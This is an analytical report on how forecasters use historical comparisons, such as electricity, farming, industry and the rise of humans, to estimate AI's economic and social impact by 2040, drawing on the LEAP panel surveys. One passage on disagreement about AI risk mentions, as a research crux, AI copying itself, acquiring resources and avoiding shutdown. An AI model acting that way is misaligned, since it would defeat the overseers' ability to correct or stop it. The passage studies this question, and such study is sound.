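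The remaining evidence also has to distinguish Level 9 from the levels below. We would expect roughly the same rapid adoption of chatbots whether AI will matter as much as farming or only as much as the automobile, so that adoption should change the odds between those levels very little. Evidence that AI can run a research program without help would count for more, because such an AI might produce many other technologies. A forecaster must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Investors have put money into AI largely because the models improved, so the investment adds little evidence beyond the improvement itself.

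Alternatively, she could reject the rate of one in a thousand years. It comes from the name of the level, not from a count of past technologies, and an actual count depends on which cases she includes and how far back she goes:

| Level 9 cases | Average gap | Chance in 15 years | Increase in odds needed to reach 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver's label, "technology of the millennium" | 1,000 years | 1.5% | 31 times |
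| Agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution, since 9000 BC | about 3,700 years | 0.4% | 115 times |
| The printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, since AD 1000 | about 340 years | 4.3% | 10 times |

The experts' 32% looks much bolder when judged by the examples printed in LEAP's question than by Silver's label. It looks much less bold if we start in AD 1000 and accept Silver's placement of printing and nuclear weapons. Even with the highest of these base rates, most of the 32% has to come from evidence about AI.

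### General-purpose technologies as the class

A forecaster who regards AI as a general-purpose technology can use a longer list of precedents. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar identify 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Fourteen of them date from the late eighteenth century or later, or about one every 18 years. At that rate, the chance of a new one within 15 years is 57%. If the forecaster instead averages all 24 over the 11,000 years since people began to domesticate plants, the chance is 3%.

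Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, describe a split between researchers who accept only two or three general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution and those who accept many more. If only steam, electricity and information technology count since about 1775, the chance of another within 15 years is 16%.

These figures don't give the probability that AI will reach Level 9, because a new general-purpose technology could have much less impact than agriculture did. For someone who already considers AI a general-purpose technology, the relevant figure is the share of such technologies that reached Level 9. Four of the 24, or 17%, match Level 9 examples from Silver or LEAP: domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the wheel and the printing press. If the steam engine and the factory system also count, for their part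 in the Industrial Revolution, the share is 6 of 24, or 25%.

A forecaster who starts from 17% needs to multiply the odds by only about 2.4 to reach 32%, instead of by 31. The same forecast looks modest because she has changed the question from "How often does such a technology appear?" to "How large do technologies of this kind become?" This change is legitimate only if she has good reason to put AI in the class, and she now relies on that judgment for most of the support that the evidence had to provide before.

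Bekar and colleagues give six characteristics by which to judge membership:

- it develops together with a group of supporting technologies;
- it makes many later inventions possible;
- some of those inventions transform the economy, politics or society;
- it has no close substitutes;
- it has a wide range of applications across the economy;
- it starts out crude and becomes more complex.

The six criteria exclude effects on growth and productivity, so that researchers can investigate whether general-purpose technologies have those effects instead of assuming it. Lasers, for example, meet all six. Astronomers, surgeons and supermarket cashiers use them, but lasers fitted so easily into the existing economy that they caused little disruption. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential but never became efficient enough for wide use. A technology can therefore look like a future general-purpose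 technology and fail to become one, or become one without changing society very much.

In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) questioned the choice of technologies on the list. He objected that it omits screws, which are part of almost every machine, and asked why it includes the wheel but not the pulley, the lever and the ball bearing. He also doubted whether ships and printing presses belong, since each has only one kind of output, and found "factory production" too vague to count as a technique.

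His objections hardly change the share of technologies that reached Level 9. Adding lasers and the four devices he says are missing makes it 4 of 29, or 14%. Removing printing, the factory system and the two kinds of ship from the original list makes it 3 of 20, or 15%. The share is much less stable for the short list of steam, electricity and information technology, where it is one in three if steam is credited with the Industrial Revolution and zero if not.

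Dating the technologies is a bigger problem for estimating the arrival rate. Bekar and colleagues stress that a general-purpose technology rarely has a definite starting date, because it is a body of knowledge that grows over decades. The computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but the exact year is open to argument.

The 2040 deadline is another reason to doubt the 17% figure, because farming, the wheel and printing took centuries or longer to reach Level 9. A panelist who thinks AI has a 17% chance of ever reaching Level 9, and a one-in-three chance of doing so by 2040 if it ever does, should give a forecast of about 6%.

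### Counting years of failure

A forecaster can also base a probability on how long researchers have worked on AI without reaching their goal. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses this approach to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only how much effort is going into AI research and that it has not yet produced AGI. He then asks how likely that person should think AGI is by that date.

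He begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely before the first trial. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). There had been 64 years of failure by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 was therefore about 20%.

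Davidson considers this figure much too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. The rule's answer also depends on a trivial choice, the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

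His solution is to choose a more realistic chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is:

chance next year = 1/(N + n/v)

The number *v* controls how strongly failures change the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. With *v* at 1, her estimate falls to 1/150. With *v* at 10, it falls only to 1/105, which would make sense if she had been very sure of her starting estimate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When *v* is 1, the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years simplifies to:

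chance within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

With his central starting value of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%.

The past enters mainly through N, which he estimates from four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
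| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least |

For the class he considers most relevant, he lists 11 scientific and technological successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowers his conservative estimate. He uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 to check for absurd results. If ten fields were each trying to build a transformative technology and each had a high chance of success, several such technologies should appear every decade.

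The class of transformative developments comes closest to the impact question. Davidson assumes that there have been two in history, and he makes their probability in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, which has been much faster in modern times. A chance of 1 in 130 per year comes to about 11% over 15 years, roughly seven times the figure from Silver's label. Davidson treats it as an upper limit for AGI, because other technologies could also transform society.

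He combines the four classes by judgment rather than with a formula, and puts the first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He considers all his arguments for this range fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

The estimated probability is higher if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so many more trials would occur before 2036. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% using research effort and to 15% using computing power. He then weights each version by intuition, leaves some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high one of 18%.

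Other choices make surprisingly little difference. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. One could instead count from 5000 BC, since people have been trying to automate their work for that long. This still gives about 3% if ancient years count for less because progress was slower. Years without AGI have little effect on a forecaster who expected it to take a long time. Sixty-four such years lower a first-year chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. According to Davidson, anyone who puts the chance by 2036 below about 5% must therefore have expected from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

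If no system met Davidson's definition of AGI by the end of 2025, the calendar-year formula gives a probability of 15/(300 + 69 + 15 − 1), or 3.9%, that one will do so in the 15 years to the end of 2040. The calculation treats 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, as just another year of failure. Davidson accepts that his framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. He offers the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust.

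One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated explanation of the framework, went further and called the framework useless, because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. The objection is stronger against the 1/300 itself, which nobody can check, than against the reasoning from it, since a forecaster can instead estimate the chance of success within 100 years of effort and work backward. For instance, a 25% chance within the first century corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300.

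Davidson's results also don't translate directly into levels of impact, because they concern only when AGI will arrive.

### From past productivity to future growth

Economists usually compare AI with past technologies by estimating how much it will add to productivity. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) make this estimate in two ways, by analogy and by adding up the tasks that AI can help with.

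Aghion and Bunel compare productivity growth during a technological wave with growth before it. In Europe, output per unit of labor grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electricity. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, as firms adopted computers and the internet. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if its effect matched that of electricity, and 0.8 points if it matched that of computing. After ten years, output per worker would be about 14% or 8% higher than without AI. For comparison, they put France's underlying productivity growth at only 0.5% a year.

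This calculation counts the whole acceleration as an effect of electricity and computers, although much else changed in those years. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but some of Europe's growth after 1921 may still have been recovery from the war. They also expect the boost to be temporary. Growth fell back to 1.4% in Europe after 1932 and to 1.0% in the United States after 2007.

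Their other estimate uses the method of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It multiplies four factors:

gain over ten years = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is worth using × saving in labor costs × labor's share of costs

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, low | Aghion and Bunel, central | Aghion and Bunel, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
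| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share worth using AI for | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Added growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 1.24 points |

The results are for total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, so they aren't strictly comparable with the figures from electricity and computing. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu, but their central estimate is nearly ten times his. They put exposure three times as high because they rely on a study of the abilities jobs require, not one of individual tasks. They roughly double the share of tasks where AI is worth using because they expect computing to become 22% cheaper every year. Their estimate of the labor saving is about 50% larger, partly because they include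 a study of programmers that Acemoglu excluded for covering too narrow a task.

Although none of these differences concerns history, past technologies can help estimate the factor for where AI is worth using, because that factor is a forecast of how widely AI will spread. *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, bases its assumptions about AI adoption on how fast firms adopted earlier general-purpose technologies. Its main estimates are that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. History is more useful here than in the analogy with electricity, because this method requires assuming only that firms will adopt AI about as fast as they adopted earlier technologies, not that AI will raise productivity by the same amount.

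Estimates since 2024 have risen slightly or stayed the same. In 2025 the OECD extended its work to the other G7 economies and revised its range for growth in output per worker to between 0.4 and 1.3 points a year in the countries that stand to gain most, such as the United States and Britain. Aghion and Bunel repeated their range of 0.8 to 1.3 points in a later commentary, *What AI means for growth and jobs*. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors base their estimates on firms' investment in software, research and data. According to MS2Discovery's summary of their work, *AI as an Innovation*, they estimate that AI will add up to 1 point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

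Steam supports a much more cautious forecast. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts found that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at less than half a percentage point a year in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Mokyr reports that *Economic Transformations* likewise treats steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution up to 1830. A panelist who expects AI to follow steam's path should therefore expect almost no effect on growth by 2040, even if she thinks AI will eventually matter as much as steam.

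To derive a probability from past technologies, a forecaster has to decide how likely AI is to resemble each one. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AI will match steam at its peak, 40% computing and 40% electricity, with productivity boosts of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Her expected boost is 0.9 points a year, with a 40% chance of a boost as large as electricity's. She took the sizes of the boosts from productivity records, but chose the probabilities herself. She also gave no probability to a boost larger than electricity's, because she included no such case.

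She must also decide when the boost will come. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to give each machine its own motor instead of driving them all from a central shaft. They count AI's thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning began to replace hand-written rules, so they expect the gains within the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains around 2052, twelve years after the deadline in the impact question.

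## Arguing over which historical comparison fits AI

Forecasters who expect AI's productivity gains soon and those who expect them around 2052 both assume that AI will behave like electricity. Others instead compare AI with farming and industry, which made the whole economy grow faster. A third group thinks nothing in economic history resembles a technology that supplies intelligence, and that the nearest comparison is the rise of humans. These positions correspond roughly to Levels 8, 9 and 10 on the Technological Richter Scale.

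### AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades. They count both of those as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI's impact will be small. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
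2. Between a new capability and its widespread use, people have to build products, learn to use them, and change organizations and laws.
3. Better AI can't remove most of the limits on how fast people do these things.
4. AI's impact will therefore be gradual, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Extremely personalized software would come only in the last stage, adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives air traffic control as an example of how slow adaptation can be. The system still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

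The best-known historical evidence for slow adaptation comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that firms had bought so many computers without becoming noticeably more productive. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. In 1899, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison opened his first power station, and David linked around half of that jump to electric motors.

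Factory owners had sensible reasons to delay switching to electricity. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor, while keeping the old shafts and belts, saved little. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could put up lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But few would demolish a usable factory for these benefits, so the change had to wait until new ones were built. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot is like a factory that replaced only its steam engine. It would gain more by reorganizing how it prepares a case, but that would mean changing its staffing, its fees and perhaps the rules on who may give legal advice.

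David's explanation held up fairly well for computers, since American productivity growth rose about five years after he published it. Still, two technologies are a small sample, and David wrote that the analogy would have many limitations if taken literally. AI also reaches most users over networks and on devices they already own, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI belongs with past technologies. For example, humans also spread gradually, but they were not an ordinary animal.

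Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that their claim is about causes, not about which technologies count as normal. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't overcome them. The objection therefore succeeds only if AI could do the slow work of adaptation itself.

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor and three of their main opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The three opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses humans. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They also agreed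 that if companies develop and deploy such systems within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their view of AI as a normal technology would then have failed.

The remaining dispute is largely about dates. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The history of the dynamo doesn't resolve this dispute, because it shows how long a technology takes to spread when people have to do all the installing and reorganizing, not how long AI will need people for that work.

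### AI as a change in the growth regime

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson compared AI's possible effects with a much longer stretch of history. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods, which he called growth modes. Within each mode the economy doubled at a steady pace, far faster than in the mode before.

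| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a fourth mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century. The pattern does not indicate what would cause it, but he thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

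David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, treated growth as one accelerating process instead of a series of jumps. Leaving out the random shocks in his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = a × outputᴮ

If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate, and if B is a half, its growth rate doubles each time it quadruples in size. Growth accelerates, on this reasoning, because a larger economy feeds more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger still. If growth kept accelerating in this way, the economy would become infinitely large in a finite time, equal to 1/(B × current growth rate). With B at a half and current growth of 3% a year, that would take about 67 years.

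Roodman fitted his model to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the median date at which it reached infinity was 2047. He took this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could lead to an explosion or a collapse, since he did not think output could be infinite. The link from output to ideas has weakened because people in rich countries now have fewer children, so more output no longer means more researchers. AI could restore that link if it could do research, because a richer world could then buy more research.

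The data on ancient economies are weak. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from about 1 million to 10 million, and researchers usually calculate ancient output by multiplying population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps.

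This is a serious problem for the shape of the curve, but less so for the basic comparison. A tenfold error in the starting figure, spread over 10,000 years, changes the estimated growth rate by about 0.02 percentage points a year. That is nearly a third of the growth rate in Hanson's farming mode, so it could hide a real acceleration among farming societies or create a false one. But it is too small to explain the difference between growth in farming societies and the roughly 3% a year of a modern economy.

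The modern figures also don't match recent growth. At recent rates, world output takes about 20 years to double, not 6.3. Using 20 years, industry grew only about 45 times as fast as farming, and another speedup of that size would mean a doubling every five months instead of every sixteen days. With B at a half, Roodman's date for infinite output, 28 years after 2019, would require growth of about 7% in 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

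These models therefore give poor estimates of when growth might change and how fast it would then be. They are better evidence against assuming that growth must continue at the last century's rate. A panelist who gives Level 9 almost no probability because growth has been steady all her life is ignoring two earlier breaks in the growth rate. But both breaks took far longer to transform the world than the time left before 2040.

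### AI as something without precedent

Some forecasters think AI differs from every earlier technology in two ways. It does some of the thinking, which people using looms, engines and telephones still had to do themselves. It may also improve itself, since designing AI is a task AI could do. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion."

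The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that such a loop will begin within two to ten years. If it does, AI may become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter.

Critics answer that speeding up one part of a process moves the delay somewhere else. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work in a research project and does it *k* times as fast as people. If people do the rest at their old pace, and the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by:

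speedup = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI does | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

Making AI ten times faster makes a project ten times faster if AI does all the work, but speeds it up much less if people still do half. So both sides can agree that AI will be a normal technology for now and still disagree strongly about what happens later. Electricity will seem a good comparison to someone who expects AI to do less than 90% of the work for decades, but not to someone who expects it to eventually do all the work.

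Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can reach 100% by improving its own design, because some slow steps happen outside the computer. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they argue that building strong AGI would require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. For instance, without a reliable shortcut, a medical AI can't learn whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over ten years until patients have taken it for ten years. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement occurs.

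People who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about what would follow from them, so METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how that would affect society.

The claim that AI is unprecedented also leaves a forecaster with no past cases to count. Every important technology was new in some way. Electricity, for example, was the first to deliver power through a wire at the flick of a switch. The forecaster therefore has to show that what is new about AI removes the causes of earlier delays. If she uses the rise of humans as the nearest case, she has only one example, and it took well over 100,000 years.

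### How LEAP's panelists used history

The written rationales for the impact question contain versions of all these arguments. Murphy and colleagues report that many panelists with high forecasts argued that AI's effect on intelligence makes it unlike any earlier technology. These panelists also thought progress would build on itself, because "AI will modify AI." They often added that people were adopting AI much faster than they had adopted older inventions. Many thought that even a slow, straight-line continuation of current trends would take AI to Level 8 or higher by 2040.

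Panelists with low forecasts mainly expected bottlenecks, including energy, chips and production capacity. One thought the economy might contain thousands or even millions of obstacles that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up. Another compared AI to a population of bacteria, which grows exponentially for a while and then levels off. This panelist doubted that AI could sustain the growth Level 10 would require.

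Several forecasters used dates from the history of computing. One wrote that integrated circuits took about 15 years to change electronics, computers took about 25, and the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the same delays would end in 2037 for integrated circuits, 2047 for computers, and between 2047 and 2052 for the internet. Of these, only the integrated circuit's timetable would bring AI's main effects before the question's deadline.

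Another skeptic compared current AI to a "super-Google search" and treated it as an extension of the internet, itself an extension of the printing press. As with steam and the Industrial Revolution, AI's level then depends partly on which technology gets the credit. If the internet gets the credit for AI's achievements, AI can change a great deal and still be rated at a low level, but by the same reasoning printing would get the credit for the internet's achievements.

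Skeptics and enthusiasts both use history to support their forecasts. On driverless taxis, one panelist with a high forecast argued that technologies have historically improved very quickly once people start using them, while those with low forecasts recalled earlier overpromising. On the Millennium Prize Problems, however, low forecasters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and most high forecasters either didn't discuss that record or thought AI had made it irrelevant.

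These summaries of the reasons people gave don't prove that a historical comparison caused anyone's forecast. A panelist may have felt that Level 9 was plausible and then looked for a comparison to justify it. Terms such as "many" and "several" also don't show how common each reason was, and panelists who give the same number may have different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed high company valuations and the rapid construction of data centers to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring more people. Researchers could test whether comparisons influence forecasts by asking half the panel to consider the dynamo before answering and the other half to consider the Industrial Revolution.

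### Is AI really spreading faster?

People can already check the high forecasters' claim about adoption, and it is right if adoption means having tried the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But a computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free.

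The same survey found that people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, because most users turned to it infrequently. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the survey, later revised their methods and repeated it. By August 2025 about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 5.7% of work hours, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

That still looks fast compared with the spread of the dynamo. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power 17 years after Edison's power station opened, while generative AI passed 5% of work hours less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. If AI's share of work hours kept growing by roughly 55% a year, as it did between those two surveys, it would reach 18% in the spring of 2028. The median LEAP expert forecast that share for 2030. The growth rate is very uncertain, however, because the November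 2024 estimate has a wide range.

Hours of use may also overstate AI's impact. A factory that installed one large electric motor but kept its old belts ran entirely on electricity and gained little. Likewise, a lawyer might consult a chatbot all day at a firm that hasn't changed how it works. To test the dynamo comparison properly, researchers would need to measure how many employers have reorganized their work around AI and what they gained.

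The median expert in LEAP predicted that 40% of the panel would say in 2030 that difficulties integrating AI into organizations had significantly slowed adoption, while the median public prediction was 20%. Current evidence supports the high forecasters on how quickly people try AI, but it doesn't refute the low forecasters' claim that the later stages will take decades.

### What opponents actually disagree about

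In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement between its concerned group and its skeptics. It asked participants how they would revise their forecasts of catastrophe if certain events happened by 2030. It called an event a crux if learning whether it happened should bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

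None of the cruxes explained much of the gap, which was about 20 percentage points. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close the gap by only about one point, or 5%.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, so much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would far surpass humans and how society would respond, rather than whether AI could ever be dangerous. The researchers also found that skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, whereas the concerned group gave such arguments more weight and often saw advanced AI as similar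 to a new, more intelligent species.

This resembles the dispute over historical comparisons, although 22 people chosen for their opposing views on catastrophe can't represent everyone who forecasts AI's impact. Similarly, Asterisk reports that participants at a July 2025 workshop spent two days looking for strong near-term disagreements between the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps and found none. Both camps expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores can't show which camp is right.

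### Choosing a convenient reference class

If the next few years won't settle the dispute, each side can keep choosing past cases that support its view. Critics call this "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to electricity, the other compares it to the rise of humans, and neither has to give up a belief.

LEAP asked panelists to predict what share of American adults would use AI for companionship every day. One panelist considered Facebook the best analogy and noted that about half of adults used it daily in 2021. Another compared AI companions with therapy, estimated that about a quarter of adults go to a therapist, and expected use to level off at that share. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the Facebook comparison implies a ceiling about twice as high.

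Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, complained about a related habit in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Kahneman had used "outside view" for predictions based on the record of similar cases, but Kokotajlo observed that people had begun to use it for many other methods, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. Evidence that one of these methods works doesn't show that the others do. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method. Someone who says "the outside view" favors slow change would then have to say which past cases she means, and others could ask why she chose them.

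A forecaster can make her choice easier to challenge by listing how each comparison resembles AI, how it differs, and what would lead her to abandon it:

| Comparison | Resemblance to AI | Difference from AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Useful across the economy; employers must reorganize to benefit | AI might do some of the reorganizing | Companies deploy strong AGI by 2035 |
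| Farming and industry | Removed a limit on growth, as AI might by doing research | Took a century or longer | AI does most research for years, but growth stays near 3% |
| The rise of humans | Introduced a new source of intelligence | Humans did not need another species to build their bodies and supply their power | AI does nearly all AI research, but progress barely accelerates |

She can also use several comparisons and state how much weight she gives each. Suppose she gives electricity a weight of 60%, farming and industry 25%, and the rise of humans 15%. She thinks the chance of Level 9 or above by 2040 is 6% if electricity is the right guide, 40% if farming and industry are, and 80% if the rise of humans is. Her forecast is:

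0.60 × 6% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 80% = 25.6%

With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, it would be 38.4%. The experts' 35% in 2026 lies between the two, so a modest change in the weights is enough to move a panelist from fairly skeptical to bolder than average. She could still choose weights to get the answer she wants, but others could see the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* can produce an inconsistent hodgepodge, and that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. This is a good reason not to build a single story from premises taken from both sides. The warning doesn't count against the weighted average, which keeps the stories separate and reflects uncertainty about which one is true.

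The weights should change as evidence arrives. Suppose the panelist tracks whether AI assists with more than 30% of US work hours by the end of 2030. She gives this a 15% chance if electricity is the right guide, 50% if farming and industry are, and 70% if the rise of humans is. If AI passes 30%, Bayes' rule changes her weights to about 28%, 39% and 33%, and her forecast for Level 9 or above rises from 26% to 44%. She needs to write down the three chances beforehand, because otherwise she may persuade herself in 2030 that she had always expected this result from her favorite comparison.

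## Combining the forecasts and reading their spread

After weighing historical comparisons, each panelist gives six probabilities, one for each level. The Forecasting Research Institute collects several hundred of these sets and averages the probabilities for each level. The table combines the 2025 results from Murphy and colleagues with the results the institute published for April and May 2026.

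| Average probability | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 5 to 7 | 37% | 30% | 34.5% | 57% |
| Level 8 (electricity) | 31% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| Levels 9 and 10 together | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |
| Level 10 alone (the rise of humans) | – | 11% | 8.5% | – |

Some of these figures come from subtraction. In 2025 the experts gave 63% to Level 8 or above and 32% to Level 9 or above, which leaves 31% for Level 8. They gave 16% to Levels 5 and 6 combined, which leaves 21% for Level 7.

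The 2025 summary doesn't separate Level 10 from Level 9, but the experts' average level helps estimate Level 10's share. If all the probability on Levels 5 and 6 had been on Level 6, and all the probability on Levels 9 and 10 had been on Level 9, the average would have been 7.79. The experts who answered in both years averaged 7.86 in 2025. If the whole group had the same average, Level 10 received about 7 percentage points more than Level 5, so the 11% that Level 10 received in 2026 was probably not a dramatic change.

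The Institute plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, so the next results should come in 2027.

### How much the panel moved

The experts' average probability for Level 8 or above rose by 7 percentage points between the two surveys. Part of that rise could come from a change in who answered. Suppose 200 members of a panel each have an expected level of 8.0 and another 100 each have an expected level of 7.5, for an average of 7.83. If 60 of the members at 7.5 quit, the average rises to 7.92 even though nobody has changed their forecast.

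The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and their distance from the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

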